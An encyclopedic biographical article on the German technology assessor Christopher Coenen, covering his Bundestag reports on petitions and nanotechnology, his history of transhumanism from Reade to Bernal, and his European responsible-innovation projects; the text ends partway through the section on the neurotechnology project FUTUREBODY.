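# Christopher Coenen: technology assessment, the history of transhumanism and the journal NanoEthics

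## Training, posts and technology assessment for parliament

Christopher Coenen is a German political scientist who studies the social side of new technologies and advises parliaments on them. He heads a research group at the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS), part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), and is editor-in-chief of the academic journal *NanoEthics*. Much of his writing deals with human enhancement, the use of technology to raise human abilities beyond what healing requires, and with transhumanism, a worldview and movement whose followers want to use science and technology to radically transform the human body, mind and civilisation. He came to these subjects by helping to write technology reports for the German parliament, the Bundestag.

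Coenen studied political science at Heidelberg and at the Free University of Berlin, according to KIT's short biography, *Dipl.-Pol. Christopher Coenen*. "Dipl.-Pol." stands for the Diplom in political science, a German degree at roughly master's level. According to his ITAS staff page, also titled *Dipl.-Pol. Christopher Coenen*, he was an ITAS researcher working at the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) from 2002 to 2009, and he has worked at ITAS itself since 2009.

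ITAS gives 2002 as the year Coenen started there and lists him with only a diploma. As his employer, it is the better authority on both points, but two other sources differ. The Karlsruhe art and media centre ZKM gives the year as 2003 in *Christopher Coenen*, and a Slovenian journal put "PhD" after his name when it printed his *Transhumanism in Emerging Technoscience as a Challenge for the Humanities* (2014). The publication list on his ITAS staff page goes back to TAB papers on new media and culture from 2001, so he had probably been contributing to the office's work before he joined its staff.

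His current group is called "Life, Innovation, Health, and Technology" in English. According to ITAS's *Research group "Life, Innovation, Health, and Technology"*, the group's members start from the idea that the boundary between life and technology is growing more permeable, and they study this in neurotechnology, prosthetics, synthetic biology and digital health care. Quantum technology is a supplementary topic.

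### Technology assessment and the office at the Bundestag

Technology assessment (TA) is interdisciplinary research on the consequences of technologies, done largely to advise parliaments, governments and the public. Armin Grunwald, in *Science Advice to Parliaments*, traces it back more than fifty years, to a growing awareness of the harm that technologies could do. Parliamentary TA began in the US Congress, and many European parliaments have adopted it since the 1980s. In his 2014 article, Coenen says TA can be defined either as the part of science and technology studies closest to political decisions, "with a rather technocratic past", or as a field in its own right.

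ITAS is one of the larger institutes in this field, with about 170 employees according to KIT's job advertisement *University Professorship W3*. In the lecture slides *Emerging Medical Technology in Politics and Society*, Coenen (2018) describes its product as "knowledge for action". The Bundestag, which ITAS serves through the TAB office, comes first on his long list of customers, which also includes federal and state ministries, the European Commission and the European Parliament.

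The Bundestag needed seventeen years to get such an office. The Christian Democrats, then in opposition, moved for one in 1973, the year after Congress had set up its own. The parties then argued about where it should be based, a debate described in TAB's *About us*. By 1989 the Social Democrats wanted a scientific unit of about fifteen people inside parliament and the Greens wanted a foundation, while the governing Christian Democrats and Free Democrats preferred to hire an outside institute. The governing parties had the majority, and in August 1990 the Bundestag signed a three-year contract with the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe, which later became part of KIT. It made the arrangement permanent in 1993. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Büro für Technikfolgen-Abschätzung*, parliament chose an outside institute to tie the office closely to Germany's existing science. ITAS,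 which had a different name until 1995, has run TAB from the start. The current contract lasts until the end of August 2028.

Any Bundestag committee or parliamentary group can propose a topic for a report. TAB's scientists assess whether research can answer the question and how a project might approach it. A group of members, one from each party, then selects topics by consensus, and the research committee makes the formal decision. TAB reports that the committee approved the 2026/27 programme in this way in June 2026, with new projects on artificial intelligence, health and sustainable technologies. During a project, the TAB team does its own research, proposes outside experts for the central questions, and discusses interim results at workshops in the Bundestag. At the end, the same group of members reviews the text and recommends whether the committee should approve it and publish it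 as a parliamentary paper.

Members of parliament choose the questions and accept the finished work, but neither the Bundestag nor KIT can tell TAB's staff what to write. The advantage is that members of rival parties can argue from a text they all ordered. Presumably, though, a topic the parties cannot agree on has little chance of being chosen, and staff who need approval from every side have some reason to write cautiously.

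Grunwald is responsible to the Bundestag for the results. He has a doctorate in physics and later qualified as a professor in philosophy. His CV, DeGEval's *Prof. Dr. Armin Grunwald*, lists him as head of ITAS since 1999 and of TAB since 2002. He still held both posts in 2026. He signed the activity report that TAB (2026) published in May as head of the office, and ITAS named him as head of the institute in June.

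### Reports on space, the internet and petitions

In his first years at TAB, Coenen wrote mostly about the internet, especially its role in politics. His publication list includes final reports on e-commerce (2002), the internet and democracy (2005) and the internet in development cooperation with Africa (2007), as well as a 2003 report on the military use of space and the possibilities for arms control there. In connection with the democracy project, he also wrote about how online communication affects the political public and the role of parliament, and in 2005 about whether weblogs could improve the exchange between politicians and citizens.

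The study of electronic petitions belongs to the same line of work, but this time the Bundestag was asking about its own experiment. In September 2005 it had opened a two-year pilot scheme called "Public Petitions", which let people submit a petition online and have it published, collect signatures for it and discuss it in a forum. Riehm, Coenen and colleagues evaluated the scheme for the Petitions Committee in *Public electronic petitions and civil participation* (2008). They asked whether more petitions came in, who took part, how people argued in the forums, and whether these arguments reached the members who had to decide on the petition. For comparison they added case studies of the Scottish Parliament, the British prime minister's petition site, South Korea, Norway and the Australian state of Queensland. Their book version, *Bürgerbeteiligung durch E-Petitionen*, includes these case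 studies.

TAB's main reported result is that the internet had made the petition process more transparent. This is a modest finding, since publishing petitions and letting people discuss them openly makes the process more transparent almost by definition. The evidence that e-petitioning lasts is more interesting. TAB's *Electronic petitioning and modernisation of petitioning systems in Europe* records that the pilot became a routine service, and two of Coenen's co-authors found much the same elsewhere. In *Electronic Petitions and Institutional Modernization*, Lindner and Riehm (2009) compared parliamentary systems in several countries and concluded that e-petitions had moved beyond the experimental stage, unlike most other official forms of online participation. Neither the service's survival nor its transparency shows how much e-petitions influence committee decisions.

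### The nanotechnology report and vision assessment

The project that turned Coenen towards visions of the future was a study of nanotechnology, which began in September 2001 on a proposal from the Free Democrats. In *Nanotechnology*, Paschen, Coenen and colleagues (2003) use the word as an umbrella term for technologies that deal with structures and processes on the scale of a nanometre, a billionth of a metre, where quantum effects become increasingly important. They rate it a key technology that could change whole fields of engineering. In *Nanotechnologie in Forschung, Entwicklung und Anwendung*, Oertel, a member of the team, calls the study the first comprehensive survey of the field in Germany. Most of the study covers research and applications in information technology, the life sciences and other industries.

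The word "nanotechnology" caused difficulty because it also had a far more dramatic meaning. The American engineer Eric Drexler had done much to popularise it with *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about tiny machines that would build things atom by atom. His argument depends on self-replication. A machine that can build almost anything can build a copy of itself, and the copies can do the same, so goods become almost free, without labour or damage to the environment. Drexler also expected thinking machines, and a medicine that would end the fixed human lifespan around 2040. But machines that copy themselves without limit might also consume everything around them, a scenario known as "grey goo".

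In 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, drew on such scenarios in the essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He warned that self-replicating technologies might destroy humanity and wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work. The essay reached German newspapers just as governments were starting large nanotechnology programmes. Scientists and research managers who had tolerated Drexler's ideas for years now hurried to push him out of the field. Coenen calls this "boundary work", the sociologist Thomas Gieryn's term for scientists' efforts to separate science from what they do not want to count as science.

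In 2002 the TAB team noticed an inconsistency in a United States initiative for "converging technologies", the merging of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (NBIC). The research manager Mihail ("Mike") Roco and the sociologist William Bainbridge had started the initiative, which had support from the National Science Foundation, the Department of Commerce and the military research agency DARPA. Its leading figures condemned Drexler, yet some of the visions within it were at least as far-reaching as his. Participants at its first workshop seriously discussed uploading human minds to computers, and Coenen describes Bainbridge as a senior transhumanist.

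Herbert Paschen, then TAB's director, decided how the report would treat Drexlerian and transhumanist visions. They would have their own chapter and get some attention in the chapter on ethical and social questions, but they would play no role in the chapters on the state of the science and its applications. In 2014, Coenen admitted that this was boundary work as well, though it left the visions "quite a lot of room".

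For that chapter the team used vision assessment, an approach that TA researchers, above all Grunwald, had developed shortly before. It examines who promotes far-reaching visions of future technology, what assumptions they make, and what effects the visions have in the present. A forecaster studying mind uploading tries to say whether and when it will happen, and that answer can only be checked later. Someone doing vision assessment starts from the fact that people at a government-backed workshop discussed it, and asks who they were, what they had to assume about the mind for the idea to make sense, and whether the discussion helped anyone win money or public support. Researchers can answer these questions now from documents and interviews, and the answers remain useful even if mind uploading never happens.

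In practice the distinction is less clear, because members of parliament also want to know whether a vision is realistic. Coenen reports in the 2018 slides that outside experts helped to judge this in a later Bundestag project on the merging of humans and machines. These judgements are forecasts that events can prove wrong.

The Bundestag printed the nanotechnology report in March 2004 as *TA-Projekt* (2004). By Coenen's summary, the report found that talk of converging technologies fed hopes for a deep change in the human condition, in which old dreams such as the end of poverty or even of death would come true. It also warned, in his summary, that readers who were sceptical of Drexler and Joy should not overlook the very far-reaching optimistic visions that the NBIC initiative and other "respectable" players had developed too.

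Coenen remembers the report getting a friendly reception. Several well-known scientists wrote to say that they had found the discussion of visions useful, and politicians of various parties gave similar warnings against nanofuturism. All parties nevertheless tended to be more enthusiastic about nanotechnology than the authors were. TAB claims in its newsletter that the government's projects and programmes from 2005 onwards clearly followed the needs for action set out in the report. Both accounts come from insiders, and the government was already spending on nanotechnology, so it might have adopted many of the same measures without the report.

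### Nordmann's objection

*If and Then* (2007), an article by the philosopher Alfred Nordmann in the first volume of *NanoEthics*, gives a reason to doubt whether parliamentary advisers should spend time on such visions. Nordmann criticised what he called speculative ethics for the way it uses conditionals. An ethicist begins by saying that if nanotechnology one day lets us link brains directly to machines, we will face certain moral problems and had better prepare for them. The ethicist then treats this merely possible future as something that demands attention today, although nobody has shown that it is likely. Nordmann regarded ethical concern as a scarce resource, so any concern given to incredible futures is lost to developments already under way.

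Technology assessors cannot accept Nordmann's complaint without some reservation, because they need to work early. Once a technology is everywhere, a parliament has much less left to decide. But Nordmann objected more to credulity than to earliness, and vision assessment has a fairly good reply to that, because it does not assume that the promises will come true. The NBIC initiative existed in 2002 whether or not its promises were sound. Public agencies backed it, and a legislature with its own research budget had reason to understand it. In 2014 Coenen named Nordmann among the philosophers and sociologists who had the same goals as the team, or similar ones, and who became partners in what he calls "a rich cooperation".

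The point about scarcity is harder to answer. An hour spent on Drexler's critics, even sceptically, is an hour not spent on, say, the toxicity of particles already on sale. In the 2003 report, the visions seem to have taken little attention from such problems, since Paschen's plan kept them out of the technical chapters, and the government programmes that TAB counts among the report's successes include research on how to measure nanomaterials and handle them with precaution. The parties' enthusiasm may also point to a subtler risk, that politicians who have publicly rejected grey goo and immortality can feel sober while believing quite generous promises about growth and jobs. The report tried to guard against this by being sceptical of the respectable players as well.

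Vision assessment has no rule for when to stop studying a vision. Assessors study a vision because it has influential backers, and study by a parliament's own advisers makes it a little more respectable. This hardly matters for one chapter in a long survey, but it matters more for Coenen's later work, in which enhancement and transhumanism became the main subject.

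## Human enhancement and the history of transhumanism

Human enhancement is a practice, while transhumanism is a belief about the future of the human species, though the two come up in the same debates and people often treat them as one thing. A student who takes a stimulant to study through the night is practising enhancement, whatever she believes about that future. In *Transhumanism and its Genesis*, Coenen (2014) includes among transhumanist hopes the "uploading" of individual minds onto hardware, a nearly telepathic connection between them, and the expansion of humanity into space.

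Human enhancement and transhumanism can each exist without the other. Coenen points to people who experiment on themselves with implants, following the engineer Kevin Warwick or the performance artist Stelarc. Some of them take their ideas from Donna Haraway's feminist writing on cyborgs, which are part organism and part machine. Many do not know or do not accept the story that their implants are a first step towards a new species. In his other article of 2014, on transhumanism and technology assessment, Coenen is less careful and says that even the unconvinced perform "a sort of practical transhumanism". That stretches the word too far, since it would make almost anyone with an implant a transhumanist.

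### Enhancement as a way of looking at technology

In 2012 Coenen, Grunwald and the philosopher Arianna Ferrari argued in *NanoEthics* that, strictly speaking, there are no enhancement technologies. In Coenen's summary, any technology automatically becomes one when it serves the goal of enhancement. For example, the hormone erythropoietin (EPO) raises the number of red blood cells, which helps kidney patients with anaemia and also helps healthy cyclists win races, so whether its use counts as enhancement depends on the purpose. Coenen therefore calls enhancement "one specific perspective on developments in science, technology, medicine and society", and denies that it is a real field of science and technology.

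A parliament can ask what nanotechnology is and where industry uses it, as the Bundestag did in 2001, but nobody can draw up a complete list of enhancement technologies. Members can instead ask which abilities a society rewards, who feels pressed to improve them and who profits. Coenen had already written in 2008 about a *Leistungssteigerungsgesellschaft*, roughly a society bent on raising performance. Grunwald adds that no established branch of ethics covers the subject properly, because medical ethics deals with healing, the ethics of technology touches on enhancement only slightly, and bioethics neglects the social side.

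The category can still be useful to regulators despite this argument. Sports authorities ban EPO but exempt athletes who need it as medicine, so they regulate a purpose through a list of substances. This works because a sport has agreed rules about what counts as fair. Schools, offices and armies have no comparable agreement, so the 2012 argument is stronger there.

Coenen had by then led a study on human enhancement for STOA, the European Parliament's body for commissioning studies on science and technology. The team's 2009 report defined enhancement as a modification that aims to improve individual performance through scientific or technological intervention in the body. It distinguished between treatment that only restores or protects health, treatment that leaves a patient with more than normal abilities, and enhancement without any medical reason. The team considered both a general ban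 and a complete lack of restrictions unworkable for the European Union. It considered a cautiously favourable policy, a cautiously restrictive one and case-by-case decisions all reasonable, and did not choose among them. It also proposed a temporary European committee or working group to develop common norms.

The 2009 definition is narrower than the 2012 argument because it covers only interventions in the body. It excludes, for example, a phone that its owner uses to remember everything. This limit is practical for lawmakers, but the people who write the definition choose it, which is roughly the 2012 paper's point about the whole category.

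The Bundestag later commissioned its own study, which ITAS's project list describes in its title as being about the blurring of humans and machines between artificial intelligence and human enhancement. In their 2016 TAB report, Christoph Kehl and Coenen covered both neural implants and interfaces, which put technology into people, and robots and AI systems, which take over human abilities. Committees would normally treat these developments separately. Kehl and Coenen found that neurotechnology was used almost entirely for medical purposes and was far from the visions of humans merging with machines. The project then turned to robots and neurotechnology in nursing care, a field where parliament could make decisions. The report's picture of AI is now ten years old and mainly of historical interest.

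### Darwin, Wells and the end of man

In *Transhumanism and its Genesis*, Coenen traces transhumanist visions to Britain between the 1870s and the 1930s, which makes them older than most participants in these debates assumed. European observers tended to regard transhumanism as an American product, a kind of science fiction presented as science.

Charles Darwin ended *The Descent of Man* (1871) by remarking that the human body still bears the indelible stamp of its lowly origin. A year later Winwood Reade, a traveller in Africa who was in contact with Darwin, published *The Martyrdom of Man*, a history of the world that extends into the far future. Reade accepted the lowly origin but expected science to overcome it by giving people new bodies and making them immortal. Humanity would then settle in space, thinking and feeling as one. He saw war, famine and slavery as nature's means of progress,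 which would disappear once they were no longer needed. Coenen regards the book's last chapters as the blueprint of transhumanism because they already contain the contempt for the body, the opposition to Christianity and the idea of a godlike species that rules the universe.

H. G. Wells, whom Reade influenced, went further in a lecture to the Royal Institution in 1902. He said that the philosopher Auguste Comte had planned a final social order because he could imagine nothing higher than man, an excuse that people born after *On the Origin of Species* did not have. Wells declared that "Man is not final" and called what would come after man the most fascinating question in the world.

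Coenen explains the appeal of this vision through Immanuel Kant's idea of the sublime. Kant observed that people who face something immense or violent in nature feel both small and elevated, because they discover that they possess reason, which nature cannot overpower. Nineteenth-century geology, astronomy and biology then showed that nature was far older and larger than people had thought, so human dignity needed a new defence. Reade and Wells found one in a future where our descendants would master whatever dwarfs us now. Kant had meant an inner superiority that survived even if a storm killed you, but Wells turned it into a programme of conquest. This is Coenen's interpretation, and he does not show that either writer had Kant in mind, but it explains why their prophecies sound more solemn than a forecast of useful inventions.

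### An empire over nature

British readers of the time were familiar with the idea of conquest. Francis Bacon had already written of enlarging "the bounds of human empire" in *New Atlantis* (1627). Reade presented all past empires, including the British, as preparation for a human empire over nature. Coenen reads Reade's book as an attempt to purify the imperial dream and make it permanent, and calls early transhumanism a project of an empire to end all political empires.

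Wells disliked armies, kings and horses, as George Orwell noted in 1941, and wanted a world state run by scientific minds. Coenen thinks a form of exclusion survives in this vision. Wells separated the scientific mind from everyone else, so his division could exclude the British upper class as easily as a colonised people. He also saw the danger of a wholly rational society. In *The First Men in the Moon* (1901), the insect-like Selenites have such a society and live in peace, but they mutilate some of their young to produce slaves. Wells still went on promoting the rational world state. In the final scene of a 1936 film that he wrote, a character modelled on the physicist J. D. Bernal offers humanity a choice between "all the universe or nothing".

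### Haldane, Bernal and the physiologist's choice

Bernal and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane gave the visions technical detail. Haldane's lecture *Daedalus* (1923) predicted ectogenesis, or growing babies outside the womb, which Aldous Huxley later used in *Brave New World*. Coenen judges that Bernal's essay *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) contains almost everything in today's transhumanism except the freezing of the dead, the digital visions and arguably nanofuturism. Both men became famous as "red scientists". Coenen credits them with removing the racist remains of the imperial past from the project, and notes that both spent much of their lives supporting science in colonies and former colonies.

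Bernal's central argument starts with an eminent physiologist who breaks his neck, or finds his cells too worn to repair, and has to decide "whether to abandon his body or his life". Bernal thinks the answer is plain, since "it is brain that counts", and a brain with a supply of suitable blood is alive and can think. But a brain in a vessel needs a way to perceive and act, so engineers must connect its nerves to instruments. Once nerves can carry signals to and from machines, they can also carry them to other brains. Bernal's survivors join into compound minds, in which the individual gains a kind of immortality. In time they give up biological bodies altogether, and in the end humanity perhaps resolves itself "entirely into light".

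Bernal's case is clever because it begins as medicine. Nobody would blame the physiologist for wanting to live, and there is no obvious point between life support and compound mind at which a doctor should stop. But the case proves less than Bernal needs. A dying man has reason to keep his brain alive because he will otherwise lose everything, while a healthy person has no such reason to give up a body. The case also assumes that the brain alone makes the person, which anyone who thinks that feeling and thought depend on a living body will dispute. Even if Bernal is right about the brain, the physiologist keeps his own, so the case does not support the later idea that a person could survive as data. William Bainbridge of the NBIC initiative, for example, imagined people travelling through space as information in a "star-spanning database". Coenen complains that transhumanists reduce human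 beings to minds and information patterns, but Bernal's case makes only the first of these reductions.

In the essay, Bernal also imagines a political order in which people who prefer their old bodies may live happily on Earth, in what he calls a "human zoo", while a cyborg elite in space secretly controls them. This is an odd idea for a man of the far left, and Coenen says that Bernal tempered his technocratic zeal in his Marxist writings after the 1920s, though he never gave up his visions.

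Coenen argues that both scientists wrote such things because they needed an ideology for science. They worked to improve its funding, organisation and public standing, against churchmen and a traditional upper class whom they saw as obstacles. Haldane openly admitted this purpose in the early 1930s: "Pictures of the future are myths, but myths have a very real influence". He added that discussing them would draw attention to the need for more knowledge. His view is close to the premise of vision assessment, which the TAB team applied to nanotechnology seventy years later. This is the best-supported part of Coenen's history, because Haldane himself stated the ideological purpose.

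### Other lines of descent

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a founder of the organised movement, gives a different account in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). He starts with the search for immortality in the epic of Gilgamesh and continues through the Renaissance and the Enlightenment. Haldane and Bernal are two of many figures in this history. Bostrom thinks that transhumanism, because it emphasises individual liberty, has at least as much in common with John Stuart Mill as with Friedrich Nietzsche.

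Coenen concedes that Bacon, the Marquis de Condorcet and William Godwin had similar visions before Darwin. He argues that the later writers combined these visions with evolution and cosmic timescales, and rejected older utopias in which history reaches a final state. If transhumanism means the wish to escape death and weakness, Bostrom's long history is the right one. Coenen's account works better if it means the specific combination of replacing bodies, merging minds and settling galaxies. Neither man is disinterested, since Bostrom's history gives his movement respectable liberal ancestors, while Coenen's links it to imperialism and party doctrine.

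The biologist Julian Huxley fits Coenen's line less well than Bernal does. In a 1957 essay, Huxley proposed "transhumanism" as the name for a new belief, which he explained as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". He wanted people to realise the possibilities of human nature, while Bernal wanted to leave it behind and expected the old humanity to disappear or survive as a curiosity. The two could share friends and a faith in science without holding the same doctrine.

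There is also a gap between the 1930s and the 1970s. In *Transhumanism*, Coenen (2017) traces the organised movement to American circles of the 1970s and 1980s that mixed the counter-culture with hopes for the Space Age, such as the L5 Society, which campaigned for space colonies. Dedicated transhumanist organisations followed in the 1990s. Elsewhere he says that the British tradition had been largely forgotten by then, and that "subterranean" influences, above all science fiction, had kept it going. This is plausible. But he also writes that companies such as Google still follow an agenda developed in imperial and post-war Britain. A resemblance and a likely route of influence are thin evidence for that, since a firm could arrive at the same idea as Bernal independently.

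He seems to have become more confident about the link. According to Tsinghua University's *Lecture 63 of the THU History and Philosophy of Science Lecture Series* (2024), he told an audience in Beijing that today's technological futurism derives mainly from Bernal. He also called for "another Bernal", a scientist who knows the science, looks critically at technology and takes part in public debate. Though hostile to transhumanism, he has never been hostile to its pioneers. He has written that reading Wells and Bernal filled him with astonishment and respect, but he finds the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known transhumanist of recent decades, "often dull".

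### Salvation stories

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil wrote that a new transhumanist religion had no God yet, but would have one once intelligence had filled the universe. On the book's cover, Microsoft's founder, Bill Gates, called him the best person he knew at predicting the future of AI. From cases like this, Coenen concludes that public debate has an "ideological imbalance". In his view, unscientific and fundamentalist beliefs are kept out of the debate when they come from radical critics of technology, but myths and promises of salvation are accepted from enthusiasts.

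He presents this as a lesson from his own experience and has no systematic comparison to support it. Eric Drexler's expulsion is a counterexample, though the managers of the NBIC initiative had equally bold visions and were not expelled. It seems that the barrier exists at both ends, and that at the enthusiastic end a good position in industry or research policy helps people get past it.

Coenen thinks transhumanism resembles Gnosticism more than any other religious tradition, a more exact comparison than the usual jibe that it is a cult. Gnosticism was a group of religious currents in antiquity whose followers believed that a lesser god had made the world and that something divine in human beings was trapped in it. They regarded the body and the Earth as prisons. Transhumanists call the body outdated, and Bernal imagines the Earth turned into a zoo. Both groups find it unacceptable that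 the world came about without a good plan.

Unlike the Gnostics, who wanted to escape from creation, transhumanists want to use machines to remake it properly in this world. They would take the place of the maker whom the Gnostics despised. Coenen considers them modern for this reason, and he warns against using "Gnostic" as a scare word, as some Catholics have done.

He relies here on the German philosopher Hans Blumenberg, who argued that the idea of progress grew out of real, limited advances in fields such as astronomy and engineering, and did not begin as a disguised form of Christian hope. People only later used it to answer questions that the story of salvation had left behind, about the meaning of history and the defeat of death, and this overstretched it. The advantage of Blumenberg's account is that one can believe transhumanists who say they are atheists, because it treats them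 as holding a modern idea and expecting too much of it.

### Harris and Savulescu

Coenen's harshest criticism is of John Harris and Julian Savulescu, two philosophers who work on enhancement in Britain. He calls the transhumanism of such ethicists "deeply misanthropic, even malign". He thinks they make a fetish of certain cognitive abilities and see disabled people much as the old eugenicists saw the "feebleminded".

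Harris and Savulescu hold a more moderate position than this suggests. Harris argues in *Enhancing Evolution* (2007) that we cure diseases because they harm people, and that the same concern for people's good gives us reason to improve on normal health. Savulescu holds that parents who can choose between embryos have a moral reason to pick the child expected to have the best life. Both reject the state coercion that made the old eugenics notorious, and both say that disabled people have the same moral worth as anyone else.

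Coenen's charge of misanthropy is a personal judgement, and the article containing it offers little support. The charge of ableism, the habit of ranking people by their abilities, deserves more attention. Anyone who compares the prospects of two embryos needs a view about which abilities make a life go well, and many disabled people say that others badly underestimate how good their lives are. Coenen follows Gregor Wolbring, a co-author of the STOA study, in treating enhancement as the latest form of a general obsession with ability. He hopes that people will learn not to judge individuals by what they can do. This cannot apply in every case, since hospitals have to judge surgeons by their skill, but it is reasonable when the question is what someone's life is worth.

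### From socialism to the technology billionaires

Most of the early thinkers were socialists, and Bernal imagined a socialist world society as the foundation for the conquest of space. Today's backers are a different group. In 2014, Coenen listed Peter Thiel, who funded transhumanists; the Russian multimillionaire Dmitry Itskov, whose 2045 Initiative aimed to move personalities into non-biological carriers; and Google's co-founder Larry Page, who looked forward to brain implants that supply facts on demand. He also quoted Page's partner Sergey Brin, who expected machines one day to reason and do things better than people can. Brin's expectation is now weaker evidence of an ideology, because many people who have no wish to leave their bodies share it.

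In the 2017 paper, Coenen asks whether transhumanism is a progressive vision or "liberal capitalism's last ideological resort", but he does not choose between them. He says that its foundations are collectivist despite its talk of individual choice, because it is a story about the destiny of the species, and that this story has served British imperialism, communism and digital capitalism in turn. The second point weakens the first. If the same vision can serve such different systems, we can infer little about its current politics from its socialist origins. Those origins do show, however, that libertarians are not the only people who could want such a future, which is awkward for left-wing critics who think of transhumanism as entirely their opponents' idea.

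His recent lectures apply this history to AI and to American politics. In April 2025 he spoke in Shanghai on Western visions of superintelligence, meaning machines far more intelligent than people. Fudan University's *Exploring the Ethical Frontier of Machines and Humanity’s Future* (2025) reports that he began with the satire of the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler and warned against stories that set humans against machines. He also described a path in which people learn from superintelligence and merge with it, but the report does not make clear whether he recommended it. In November he gave another lecture in Shanghai, "The Socialist Roots of Transhumanism and Their Relevance for the Singularity Concept". The Singularity is the supposed point at which self-improving machines advance beyond human understanding. ITAS lists only the titles of this lecture and of a German one from the same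 week on the ideology of transhumanist-minded oligarchs, without recording his argument in either.

Coenen has also written about TESCREAL, an acronym that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres popularised in 2023 for transhumanism and six related outlooks. These include effective altruism, which aims to do the most good with the available means, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. In *TESCREAL, Religion and the Question of Gnosticism*, Coenen (2025) says that this set of outlooks has shaped the thinking of Elon Musk, Thiel and other "tech oligarchs", and asks how much of it is Gnostic. The acronym is convenient, but it groups together people who strongly disagree. Some effective altruists want to slow AI down because they fear it could destroy humanity, while some investors want to build it as fast as possible.

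At a Vienna conference in June 2025, Coenen and the Argentine scholar Hernán Borisonik called for technology assessment to confront right-wing libertarianism. They write in the programme, published by the Austrian Academy of Sciences (OeAW), that neoliberals merely played down social concerns, whereas right-wing libertarians such as Argentina's president Javier Milei attack state institutions directly and put an almost religious trust in technical solutions. Technology assessment depends on those institutions and on some respect for rational argument.

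It is hard to say how far an adviser to parliaments can go in such a confrontation. According to re:publica's *#rp25 speaker Christopher Coenen* (2025), an announcement for a talk in Berlin, he considers revolutionary action all the more necessary now, from the workplace to transnational organisation. He is free to think so, but some members of parliament will find it harder to accept a TAB report as common ground if its author has called for a revolution.

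## Responsible innovation in European projects and quantum technology

Responsible research and innovation (RRI) is a policy approach that brings ethical reflection and the public into research while the research can still be steered. The standard European definition, from the Rome Declaration of November 2014, is the continuing process of "aligning research and innovation to the values, needs and expectations of society" (quoted in Stahl 2022, *Realising Ethics and Responsible Innovation in a Large Neuroinformatics Project*). A weakness of this definition is that hardly anyone could object to it, since societies disagree about their values and it doesn't specify whose expectations count. Britain's engineering research council has a more practical version, which the sociologist de Saille (2022), in *New horizons, old friends*, gives as four steps: anticipate, reflect, engage and act.

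A brain implant illustrates how RRI differs from research ethics review and technology assessment. Before a company tests the implant on patients, a research ethics committee checks the planned trial, including whether patients understand the risks and can withdraw. Technology assessors might tell a parliament how such implants could affect hospitals and insurers. RRI would involve patients while the engineers are still deciding what the implant should do, and the engineers would have to be willing to change the design.

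The three overlap in practice. Technology assessment institutes run many RRI projects, and the Human Brain Project used its ethics management to promote RRI. This European research programme ran from 2013 to 2023 with about €450 million from the European Commission. *Ethics Management and Responsible Research and Innovation in the Human Brain Project*, by Rainey, Stahl and colleagues, describes this use of ethics management.

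Coenen's ITAS page also lists several smaller European projects. CONTECS dealt with converging technologies, which he knew from the Bundestag's nanotechnology study. EPOCH used human enhancement as a test case for the role of ethics in public policy, and SYNTH-ETHICS covered the ethical and regulatory questions of synthetic biology. PRISMA tried out RRI in industry.

### SYNENERGENE

Synthetic biologists design biological parts and systems that do not exist in nature, or redesign existing ones. SYNENERGENE was a project to get Europeans talking about this while the field was still young. It ran from July 2013 to June 2017, with 27 partners in 16 countries and €3.96 million from the European Union, according to SYNENERGENE's *Fact Sheet*. Coenen led the project's coordination at KIT. The partners included synthetic biologists, companies, science museums, artists, the theatre in Freiburg and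 the ETC Group, a campaign organisation that is very critical of the technology.

Coenen (2017) reports more than 120 planned events and many unplanned ones in *Final Report SYN-ENERGENE*. The largest was a three-hour session at the German Protestant Church's national gathering in Stuttgart in June 2015, which about 1,200 people attended. At one of the smallest, in Karlsruhe, Coenen appeared on stage with a biohacker and an actor before about 25 people. A film festival in Vienna drew 100 submissions from 17 countries, and the organisers later sent the films to 32 places, including one in Antarctica.

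The work with iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer organisms, came closest to what RRI is meant to do. The Rathenau Institute, a Dutch technology assessment body, led five exercises in which teams wrote scenarios about how society might use their inventions and what could go wrong. Selected teams received €5,000 and advice from a project partner. The students were still choosing what to build, and many will presumably go on to run laboratories. Coenen reports that European ideas of RRI are now "strongly present" among iGEM participants.

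RRI depends on established scientists and companies because they decide what gets made, but they were harder to involve than civil society organisations. Each group had its own forum, and the civil society organisations put a good deal of time and money into theirs because they were already campaigning on the subject. Coenen writes that such activities are not "core business" for companies and scientists, who might sometimes prefer to stay away.

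At the project's closing workshop in Brussels in April 2017, participants concluded that research on the risks of synthetic biology was falling further behind innovation and that Europe lacked proper oversight of biosecurity, the protection against deliberate misuse. They also noted that industry and civil society may share values and still misunderstand each other, because companies look for technical solutions to large problems while campaigners look for social ones. The project's two-round online survey, with 31 and then 28 respondents, found strong agreement on the size of the costs and benefits of several applications. The group was small, however, and the survey used the Delphi method, which is designed to bring opinions closer together by showing respondents what the others think.

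The Austrian Academy's technology assessment institute analysed many of the public events. It advised organisers to keep to concrete examples, confront people with different perspectives on the subject, turn lectures into conversations, and make it clear that emotions are welcome.

The final report on the nearly €4 million SYNENERGENE project covers events, audiences and press coverage well but is cautious about effects, where the partners hope to have raised awareness. Coenen gives no case of a company dropping a product or a regulator rewriting a rule because of the project. Four years may be too short for such changes, and the project, set up for "mutual learning", did not promise them. On this evidence, SYNENERGENE succeeded as public education, but it is unclear whether it influenced synthetic biology itself.

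### FUTUREBODY

Coenen's next large project, FUTUREBODY, dealt with neurotechnology, meaning devices that interact with nerves, sense organs or the brain. ERA-Net NEURON, a network of research funders, selected it in a 2017 call. The network's *ELSA Project FUTUREBODY* dates the project from 2017 to 2022, but work seems to have begun in 2018, the start date in ITAS's *FUTUREBODY*. The German research ministry paid for the German part. The Austrian science fund FWF gave €201,555 to Biofaction, the Viennese company that had also run the SYNENERGENE film festival. The other partners were the University of Freiburg, under the philosopher Oliver Müller, and the University of Calgary, under Gregor Wolbring, Coenen's co-author on the STOA enhancement study. Coenen coordinated the whole project, with Silvia Woll as a further coordinator at ITAS.

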